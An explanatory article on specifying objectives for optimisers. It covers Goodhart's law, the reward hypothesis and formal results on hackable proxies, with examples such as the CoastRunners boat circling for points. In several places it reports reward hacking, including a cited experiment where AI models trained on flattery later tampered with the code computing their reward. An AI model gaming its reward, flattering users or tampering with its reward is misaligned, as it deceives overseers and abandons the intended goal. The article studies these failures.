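# Specifying objectives for automated optimisation: reward specification and its limits

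## Optimisers, objectives and proxies

Reward specification means choosing the rule an automated process uses to decide which results are better. The process may be a training algorithm for an AI system, a computer search that imitates natural selection, or a company's routine for testing changes to its website. Each is an *optimiser*, a process that proposes changes, scores them and keeps the ones that score better. Optimisers improve whatever the score measures, and the score is usually a stand-in for what people want. A publisher that wants satisfied readers counts clicks, and a software team that wants working code counts passed tests. Such stand-ins often work for a while and then fail, because a search for high scores also finds results that score well without being what people want.

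### The optimisation loop

Every optimiser repeatedly varies an existing candidate, scores the result, and keeps or discards it. Each round starts from whatever survived the last. Nobody has to know why a variation scored well, so people can use the loop to find designs they could not have worked out by hand. For the same reason, a high score is no evidence that the result came about in the way the designers intended.

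Evolutionary search is the clearest example of an optimiser. An engineer who needs a light, strong bracket has a program generate a hundred random shapes and simulate a load on each. The program keeps the ten with the most strength for their weight. It then makes a hundred new shapes by copying those ten with small random changes, or by combining parts of them, and simulates again. After a few hundred rounds, the surviving shapes may look unlike any in the first batch.

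A long sequence of A/B tests is an optimiser in which people supply the variations and a measure, such as purchases per visitor, determines which are kept. In each test, a company shows the current version of a web page to a random half of its visitors and a changed version to the other half, then compares the two groups on that measure. If the changed page does better by more than chance would explain, it becomes the current page, and the next test starts from there.

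### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained AI players this way on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

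1. The AI player, or *agent*, observes the *state* of the game, here the picture on the screen.
2. It chooses an *action*, such as a jump. The rule that links states to actions is its *policy*.
3. The game moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*: 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The rule behind these numbers is the *reward function*.
4. After many such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

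At first the agent has no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to explore, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, and it reaches its first coins largely by luck. Exploration generates candidate actions, the reward scores them, and adjusting the policy retains those that score well.

A reward may come long after the action that earned it. Training therefore aims at the total over a whole run and not at the next reward alone. The usual total is a discounted sum, and the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that makes its average as large as possible:

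$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\tau$ is one run of the game under the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such runs. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a coin worth 10 counts for about 3.5 if the agent reaches it at step 10 and about 1.2 at step 20, so the quicker route scores higher. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a smaller $\gamma$ gives more weight to immediate rewards relative to distant ones. The choice of $\gamma$ is part of the objective because it can change which policy scores highest.

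### What the optimiser measures and what people want

The *objective* is the rule an optimiser uses to decide which of two results is better, usually a number to raise or lower. The *intended goal* is what the people who set the objective want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The two rarely coincide because the intended goal is often hard to measure. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a robot whose designers want a clean house. Since cleanliness is hard to measure objectively, they might settle for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the optimiser raises in place of the intended goal, such as the weight of dust the robot picks up.

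Much of AI training now relies on proxies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero points out that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Some developers add another proxy by training a second model to predict human judgements and using its predictions as the reward.

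A proxy can differ from the true objective without being misspecified. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^{\star}$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and call the proxy misspecified when it does not rank results in the same order as the true objective. A dust scale that reads double is harmless by this standard, because the better of two cleaning runs still scores higher. Scoring a robot by the weight of dust it picks up is a worse flaw, because the robot could tip its bag onto the carpet, sweep up the same dust again and outscore a robot that had cleaned the house once.

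The flaw matters only if the search reaches it. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the optimiser searches for high scores, for example how many candidates it tries or how far it moves from the starting behaviour. Under light pressure the robot sweeps floors, because sweeping is the first behaviour that earns points, but under heavier pressure it may find the trick with the bag. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. A more capable system can also search more effectively. Rogero reports that more capable AI models exploit their measures in more sophisticated ways, although the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

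### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this effect comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdowns, but the worst seemed to be in the measures the banks had picked as targets.

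At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account on a central-banking blog in 2018, he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

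Neither wording explains how the failure happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It names four kinds, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone ends up with some tall people who play badly. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus a random error, so a very high $M$ is probably partly luck. Suppose that the goal and the error vary independently, each on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among ten random candidates then has, on average, a measured score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. Among a thousand candidates, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds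 a better candidate, but the score overstates the true value by about twice as much. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can escape this. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as seemingly the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can lower the scores to match.

*Extremal* failure happens when the search goes outside the range where people have checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits.

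*Causal* failure occurs only when someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks on exam papers raises the scores without teaching the students anything.

*Adversarial* failure involves other parties with their own goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Goodhart's own explanation of the monetary targets comes close to this, because people under a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it.

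### Three faults that look alike

When an optimiser scores highly but produces a bad result, the designers may have written the wrong objective or measured a sound one badly. Even if they wrote and measured the objective well, the system may have learned something else.

The standard example of a wrongly written objective is the AI player in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. For a wrongly measured objective, Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They model this with a corruption function $C_s$, which maps the true reward in state $s$ to the reward the agent observes. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether perfect instruments would remove the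 problem. With them, the robot would have no reason to stay in the shower, but the boat would keep circling.

Both faults allow *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Many researchers call it specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues class both faults as reward corruption, because in both the observed reward differs from what the designers meant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The distinction matters for repairs because improving the rule does not fix a broken sensor.

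An agent cannot find either fault by studying its rewards alone. Everitt and colleagues proved this using regret, the true reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best policy available. If any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof compares worlds that produce the same sensor readings but have opposite true rewards. In one, for example, standing in the shower is worthless and baking cakes is valuable, while in the other the values are reversed. A policy that does well in one world does badly in the other, and the robot cannot observe which world it is in. It needs outside information, such as a guarantee from its designers that the readings are correct in certain states.

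In the CoinRun experiments, agents pursued the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they then moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. During training, "go right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin", and it was apparently easier to learn. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that gets stuck in unfamiliar surroundings has failed in a different way. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, without any change to the reward function.

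Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking, whereas Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as separate sources of trouble. The two can still act together, as they did in an experiment the paper cites. Researchers trained AI models in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The cases that follow concern objectives that people wrote or measured wrongly, not goal misgeneralisation, which arises from what a system learns in training and can occur even with a perfect objective.

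Automated improvement needs some way of choosing between two results, but it doesn't necessarily need a well-defined objective, because a person could choose by taste each round without ever stating a goal. When a proxy is used, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether people can trust it depends heavily on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the bell-curve example above, very large errors are so rare that searching harder keeps improving the result. With long-tailed errors, very large errors are more common, so the top-scoring option may rank first mainly because of an error, and further optimisation can leave people worse off than if they had stopped earlier. Designers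 seldom know beforehand which kind of error their proxy has.

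## The reward hypothesis: can every goal be written as one number?

Better measurement can bring a proxy closer to the intended goal, but a perfect reward is possible only if the goal can be expressed as a reward at all. In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can, a claim known as the *reward hypothesis*. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well thought of as maximising the expected total of one number, the reward (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). Much of reinforcement learning takes this for granted, because a researcher who accepts it can turn any task into a reward and leave the rest to a standard training algorithm.

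In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later proposed a similarly named hypothesis, that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the maximisation of reward. For example, they interpret a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a cumulative reward such as satiation. Their hypothesis is about what a learner develops when it pursues a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. A reward could express a goal perfectly and still fail to produce an agent intelligent enough to reach it. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that general intelligence needs several separate rewards.

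### From preferences to numbers

To test the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between *histories*, where a history is the full record of what an agent has observed and done. Because results are often uncertain, the preference also has to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preference.

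In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or *axioms*, under which numbers can represent preferences between gambles. Suppose the owner of a house robot prefers a clean house to a half-clean one, and a half-clean one to a broken vase.

- *Completeness*: the owner can compare any two results or gambles. The owner may like two of them equally, but must have some view on every pair.
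- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles. Since the owner prefers clean to half-clean and half-clean to a broken vase, they also prefer clean to a broken vase.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of something else into both options does not change a preference. The owner still prefers a 90% chance of a clean house to a 90% chance of a half-clean one when the other 10% is a broken vase in both cases.
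- *Continuity*: there is always a break-even gamble. At some probability, the owner is indifferent between a half-clean house for certain and a gamble between a clean house and a broken vase. An owner who would accept no risk to the vase, however small, breaks this axiom.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some *utility function* $u$ represents them, meaning that $u$ gives each history a number and the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The numbers come from the break-even gambles. If a clean house counts as 1 and a broken vase as 0, and the owner is indifferent between a half-clean house and a gamble with an 80% chance of a clean house and a 20% chance of a broken vase, then the half-clean house counts as 0.8. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

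### Goals that unfold over time

A utility function scores whole histories, but a training algorithm needs a reward at every step. One solution is to make each step's reward the change it causes in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four axioms would be enough. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step.

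Bowling and colleagues identified the extra condition that a goal must meet to have a Markov reward. They call it temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures, and let $t \cdot A$ be the history that begins with the step $t$ and continues with $A$. The condition is that putting $t$ first multiplies the strength of the preference between $A$ and $B$ by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$:

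$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

A factor of 1 leaves the preference as strong as before, and a factor of 0 means that nothing after the step matters, as at the end of a game. No step may reverse a preference. The condition fails, for example, if an owner would rather have the robot vacuum the kitchen than the hall, but would want the hall next once the kitchen is done.

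The reward then follows quickly. Take $B$ to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the step $t$ alone. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal has a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference. A version of the theorem exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

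The theorem assumes a particular reading of the hypothesis. The agent has finitely many possible observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always better. The discount may vary from step to step, whereas the usual formula has a single fixed $\gamma$. Bowling and colleagues present their result as a complete list of what the hypothesis assumes, and they decline to call the hypothesis simply true or false.

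Because $\gamma(t)$ cannot exceed 1, no step can give later rewards more weight. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, drop that limit. Besides the four axioms, they require only *memorylessness*, which means that the past never changes the ranking of two possible futures. They found that each step then needs two numbers, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on the value of everything afterwards. For example, a quiz contestant might play a card that doubles all later points. The card itself earns no points, so its reward is 0 and its multiplier is 2, and a later correct answer worth 10 brings 20. A reward that depended only on the current answer would be 10 whether or not the card had been played. A goal can be written as a plain sum of rewards only if it meets a stronger condition, *additivity*, which fixes every multiplier at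 1.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by starting from the behaviour a designer wants. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

1. a set of acceptable policies, each of which should score higher than every policy outside the set
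2. a ranking of policies, for example into great ones, good ones and ones to avoid
3. a ranking of *trajectories*, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. With it, Alice can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each of the three, they proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

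The clearest counterexample needs only two states. Suppose that a patrol robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it circles either left (L) or right (R). Its owner wants it to circle differently in the two rooms and does not mind which way round. The acceptable policies are therefore (L,R) and (R,L), and the unacceptable ones are (L,L) and (R,R). Since the robot visits the rooms equally often, the average reward of a policy that chooses $a$ in the first room and $b$ in the second is

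$$V(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_1(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_2(b)$$

Adding up the two acceptable policies counts each of the four possible rewards once. So does adding up the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

$$V(L,R) + V(R,L) = V(L,L) + V(R,R)$$

No reward can score both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right. Discounting would replace the halves with other weights, but the robot's choices would not affect those weights, so the equation would still hold. For example, if the owner gives a reward of 1 for circling left in the first room and 1 for circling right in the second, (L,R) scores 1 and both unacceptable policies score 0.5, but (R,L), which is just as acceptable, scores 0.

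This goal violates what Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, because what the robot did in one room reverses the owner's preference in the other. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, Alice prefers one policy to another although the two differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because both policies produce the same histories, so a preference between histories cannot distinguish them.

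Tasks that no reward can express also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another, though this trend may be specific to the environments they chose.

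### When the goal is one fixed policy

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one fixed policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the designer can then assign a reward of +1 to every action the policy would choose and −1 to every other action. Following the policy gives the highest possible total reward.

This does not help a designer who does not know the policy. To write the reward, the designer would need to know the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that could program the robot directly. Designers usually use an optimiser to find those actions.

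The reward is also a poor way to compare imperfect policies. A delivery robot that departs from the ideal policy once, by driving down a staircase, would score higher than one that twice takes a slightly longer route. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They therefore count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce.

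### Risk and possibility

By that standard, Skalse and Abate found several kinds of ordinary goal that Markov rewards cannot express. One is caution, as when a person prefers a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model caution with a curve that makes each extra point count for less, such as a square root or a logarithm.

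If an agent values outcomes by the square root of its total points, then starting from zero, the safe option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average, so it chooses the safe option. If it already has 100 points, the safe option is worth about 10.25 and the gamble 10.27 on average, so it gambles. The right choice depends on the total so far, which a Markov reward leaves out.

Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by a fixed scale and shift. So no Markov reward can produce totals that are the square roots or logarithms of another's. A designer can get around this in some environments. For example, if every state can be reached by only one route, the state determines the total so far, and the designer can use it to set rewards that add up to the square root or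 logarithm. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate also describe *modal* goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which a robot can satisfy without ever going back. In a single known environment, a designer could work out which states have no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But a one-way door in one building may open both ways in another, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward captures such a goal in every environment. Modal goals matter for safety because a robot that trains in a simulation and keeps away from places where an accident is possible has some margin if the simulation understates the danger, which a robot that merely avoids accidents in the simulation may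 lack.

### Incomparable values and thresholds

Other goals break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question completeness, the axiom that any two options can be ranked or judged equally good. They argue that some values may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. If two options are equally good, a slight improvement to one settles the choice, but a judge torn between justice and mercy may stay torn after such an improvement. A reward still forces the designer to decide how much of one value is worth a given amount of the other.

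*Three Dogmas* also points to the Allais paradox as a problem for independence. Many people choose a certain prize over a gamble with a higher average payout, but switch to the riskier option once the same large chance of winning nothing is added to both. Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to know what they give up by writing a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon the reward hypothesis.

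In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue from biology that an animal's drives are thresholds to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, since variables such as body temperature have lethal limits. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. A simple threshold can also be written as a reward, with a value of 1 for every step on which body temperature stays within its limits and 0 for every other step.

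The difficulty arises when the threshold applies to an average or a probability. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose a day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, a day in the burrow brings neither, and the budget allows an average risk of 1% a day. Staying in the burrow every day is then better than foraging every day, because foraging every day exceeds the budget.

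Mixing each plan equally with staying in the burrow reverses the preference, contrary to independence. The burrow plan is unchanged and still brings no food. The foraging plan becomes foraging half the time, which brings 5 units a day on average at exactly the permitted risk, so it is now better. No choice of rewards for foraging and resting can make the half-and-half plan the only best one. If foraging has the higher reward, the best plan is to forage every day, and if resting does, the best plan is never to forage. If the rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good.

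Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, cannot be ranked against each other. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, since evolution has no designer with a preference between the two for a reward to express. The argument is more relevant to whether a search needs an objective at all.

Researchers have other ways of stating goals, but each has its own limits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, checking for each pair whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. For instance, a cut-off applied to the expected total reward can express the goal of succeeding in at least half of all runs, with no credit for doing better. A reward for each whole run cannot,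 because a policy that succeeds more often always scores higher.

*Linear temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about what must always or eventually happen, can express some goals that Markov rewards cannot. But it classes each run only as a success or a failure, so when nothing is random it cannot rank three fixed policies as best, middle and worst. The most general option is to rank all policies directly, which can express any goal by definition. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. None of the 17 formalisms could both express most goals and be optimised easily with current techniques.

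### What a richer state can repair

Skalse and Abate titled an earlier workshop paper on their results *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that many of the counterexamples work only because the state leaves something out. For example, the owner of the patrol robot could add the direction of its last circle to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the next circle goes the other way. Both acceptable policies would then receive 1 for each circle, and the two unacceptable ones would receive nothing. The same method works for some of the other goals.

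| Goal | Obstacle | Does a richer state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle differently in two rooms | An earlier choice reverses a later preference | Yes, if it records the last direction |
| Double all later points | One step raises the stakes of later ones | Yes, if it records that the card is in play |
| Give each extra point less weight | The best choice depends on the total so far | Yes, if it records the total |
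| Always be able to return | The goal depends on the layout of the environment | Only if the designer knows the layout |
| Gather food within an average risk budget | Independence fails | No |
| Respect values that do not compare | Completeness fails | No |

The state can even contain the whole history, in which case the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. But an agent with two choices at each step then has more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. It will almost never meet the same state twice, so it cannot learn from earlier visits. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that such a reward may require complete memory, which neither a real agent nor a real observer has.

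A *reward machine*, one of the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared, keeps a small memory of what has happened rather than the full history. It might record whether a robot has collected a parcel, and change the reward accordingly. The designer still has to know which parts of the past matter. Enlarging the state to hold more of the past also weakens the hypothesis, because if the state may contain anything, the hypothesis adds little to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had already proved.

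Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from a preference, but it needs consistent answers about break-even gambles for every possible step. Abel and colleagues give one that either finds a reward for a task or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment and, for a task of the first kind, a list of every acceptable policy. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. So a designer who does not know which environment the agent will operate in may be unable to write a correct reward.

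## A racing boat that circled for points: rewards written by hand

Most designers never check whether their goal meets the axioms. They write a reward that seems close enough, train an agent on it and look at the result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the result of doing this in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game.

Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI included the game in a test of how well reinforcement learning systems played racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

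The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

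### A small version of the race

A simplified race with invented numbers shows when circling earns more points than finishing. At the start, the boat commits to one of two plans. It can race to the finish, which takes 50 seconds, earns 100 points and ends the run. Or it can circle the lagoon until time runs out, which earns 15 points every 10 seconds.

Racing earns 100 points. With a time limit of 60 seconds, the boat can circle six times for 90 points, so racing scores higher. At 70 seconds, a seventh circle brings the total to 105, and circling scores higher. At five minutes, circling earns 450. A designer who tested this reward in one-minute runs would see the boat race, but making the runs ten seconds longer could lead it to circle instead.

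### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the risk. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total that a policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

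$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. Rewards can still be unhackable when one of them scores two policies equally and the other does not.

Suppose the true reward in the boat example is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. With a 70-second limit, the points and the true reward form a hackable pair, because circling earns more points but racing earns a higher true reward. With a 60-second limit and only these two plans, the pair is unhackable.

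A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true preference. One that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value carries the same risk. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding all three equally is safe, but if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, the omitted details must matter less in total than any single detail that the reward includes.

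### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many trained agents instead follow *stochastic* policies, which give each action a probability. Skalse and colleagues considered all stationary policies, meaning those whose probabilities depend only on the current state. They proved that two rewards are unhackable on this set only in two cases:

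- The rewards are *equivalent*, which means that they rank all the policies in the same order.
- At least one of them is *trivial*, which means that it gives every policy the same value, as a constant reward does.

The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. Since a trivial reward gives an optimiser nothing to improve, every useful proxy whose ranking differs at all from the true ranking is hackable.

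Adding a third plan, staying at the start line, shows why. With a time limit of 60 seconds, racing earns 100 points, circling 90 and staying put 0. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of two plans, so the pair of rewards is unhackable on these three plans.

The pair of rewards becomes hackable once the boat can choose at random. A boat that races half the time and otherwise stays put averages 50 points and a true reward of 0.5. One that always circles and never finishes earns more points, 90, but a lower true reward, 0.

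The general proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and the *visit count* $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. If the boat races with probability $p$ and circles with probability $q$, its true reward is $p$ and its points are $100p + 90q$. Lowering $p$ by 0.1 and raising $q$ by 0.2 costs 0.1 of true reward and gains 8 points. Whenever two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent, some small shift like this raises one and lowers the other.

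Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if designers consider only good policies, which are the ones a competent algorithm should produce. It applies to the policies within any fixed margin of the best score, however small, and to policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small shifts in every direction.

If the policies instead form a finite list, as the deterministic policies in a finite environment do, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The designer still has to find that proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two plans always do, so a reward that distinguishes racing from circling must either agree with the true ranking or reverse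 it. With staying put as a third plan, the condition holds, and the 60-second points are an example of such a proxy.

The same paper extends the impossibility result from rewards to simulators. A designer may have a perfect reward but train the agent in an imperfect simulation. If the set of policies allows for small changes to a policy, at least one pair of policies must rank in the wrong order in the simulation, unless all the policies score equally there or rank exactly as they do in reality.

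### Why hackable does not mean harmful

A reward is hackable if a bad exchange exists anywhere among the possible policies, regardless of how likely training is to find it or how much harm it would do. In the 60-second race with random choices, the reward is hackable even though the highest-scoring policy is to race. An optimiser does what the designers want if it finds this policy, but not if it discovers the lagoon first and settles for 90 points.

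Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It also counts reversals that are no cause for concern. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, earning a low proxy reward and a high true one, but it is very unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive, and suggests that a bad result should count as reward hacking only if the proxy was reasonable in the first place.

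Harm also needs a point of comparison. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the outcome of deploying an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. An agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still leave people better off than they would be without it. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off, but not catastrophically so. To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and ask how far the agent has moved the world towards it.

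The same researchers note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies more information about what people want than is practical. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

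### Paying for progress

The simplest fix for CoastRunners would be to reward only finishing. Designers often avoid such *sparse* rewards because an agent may have to finish a whole course by luck before it receives any reward. Instead, they add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best.

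Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an older example. Their simulated cyclist had to keep its balance and reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each approach.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

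$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

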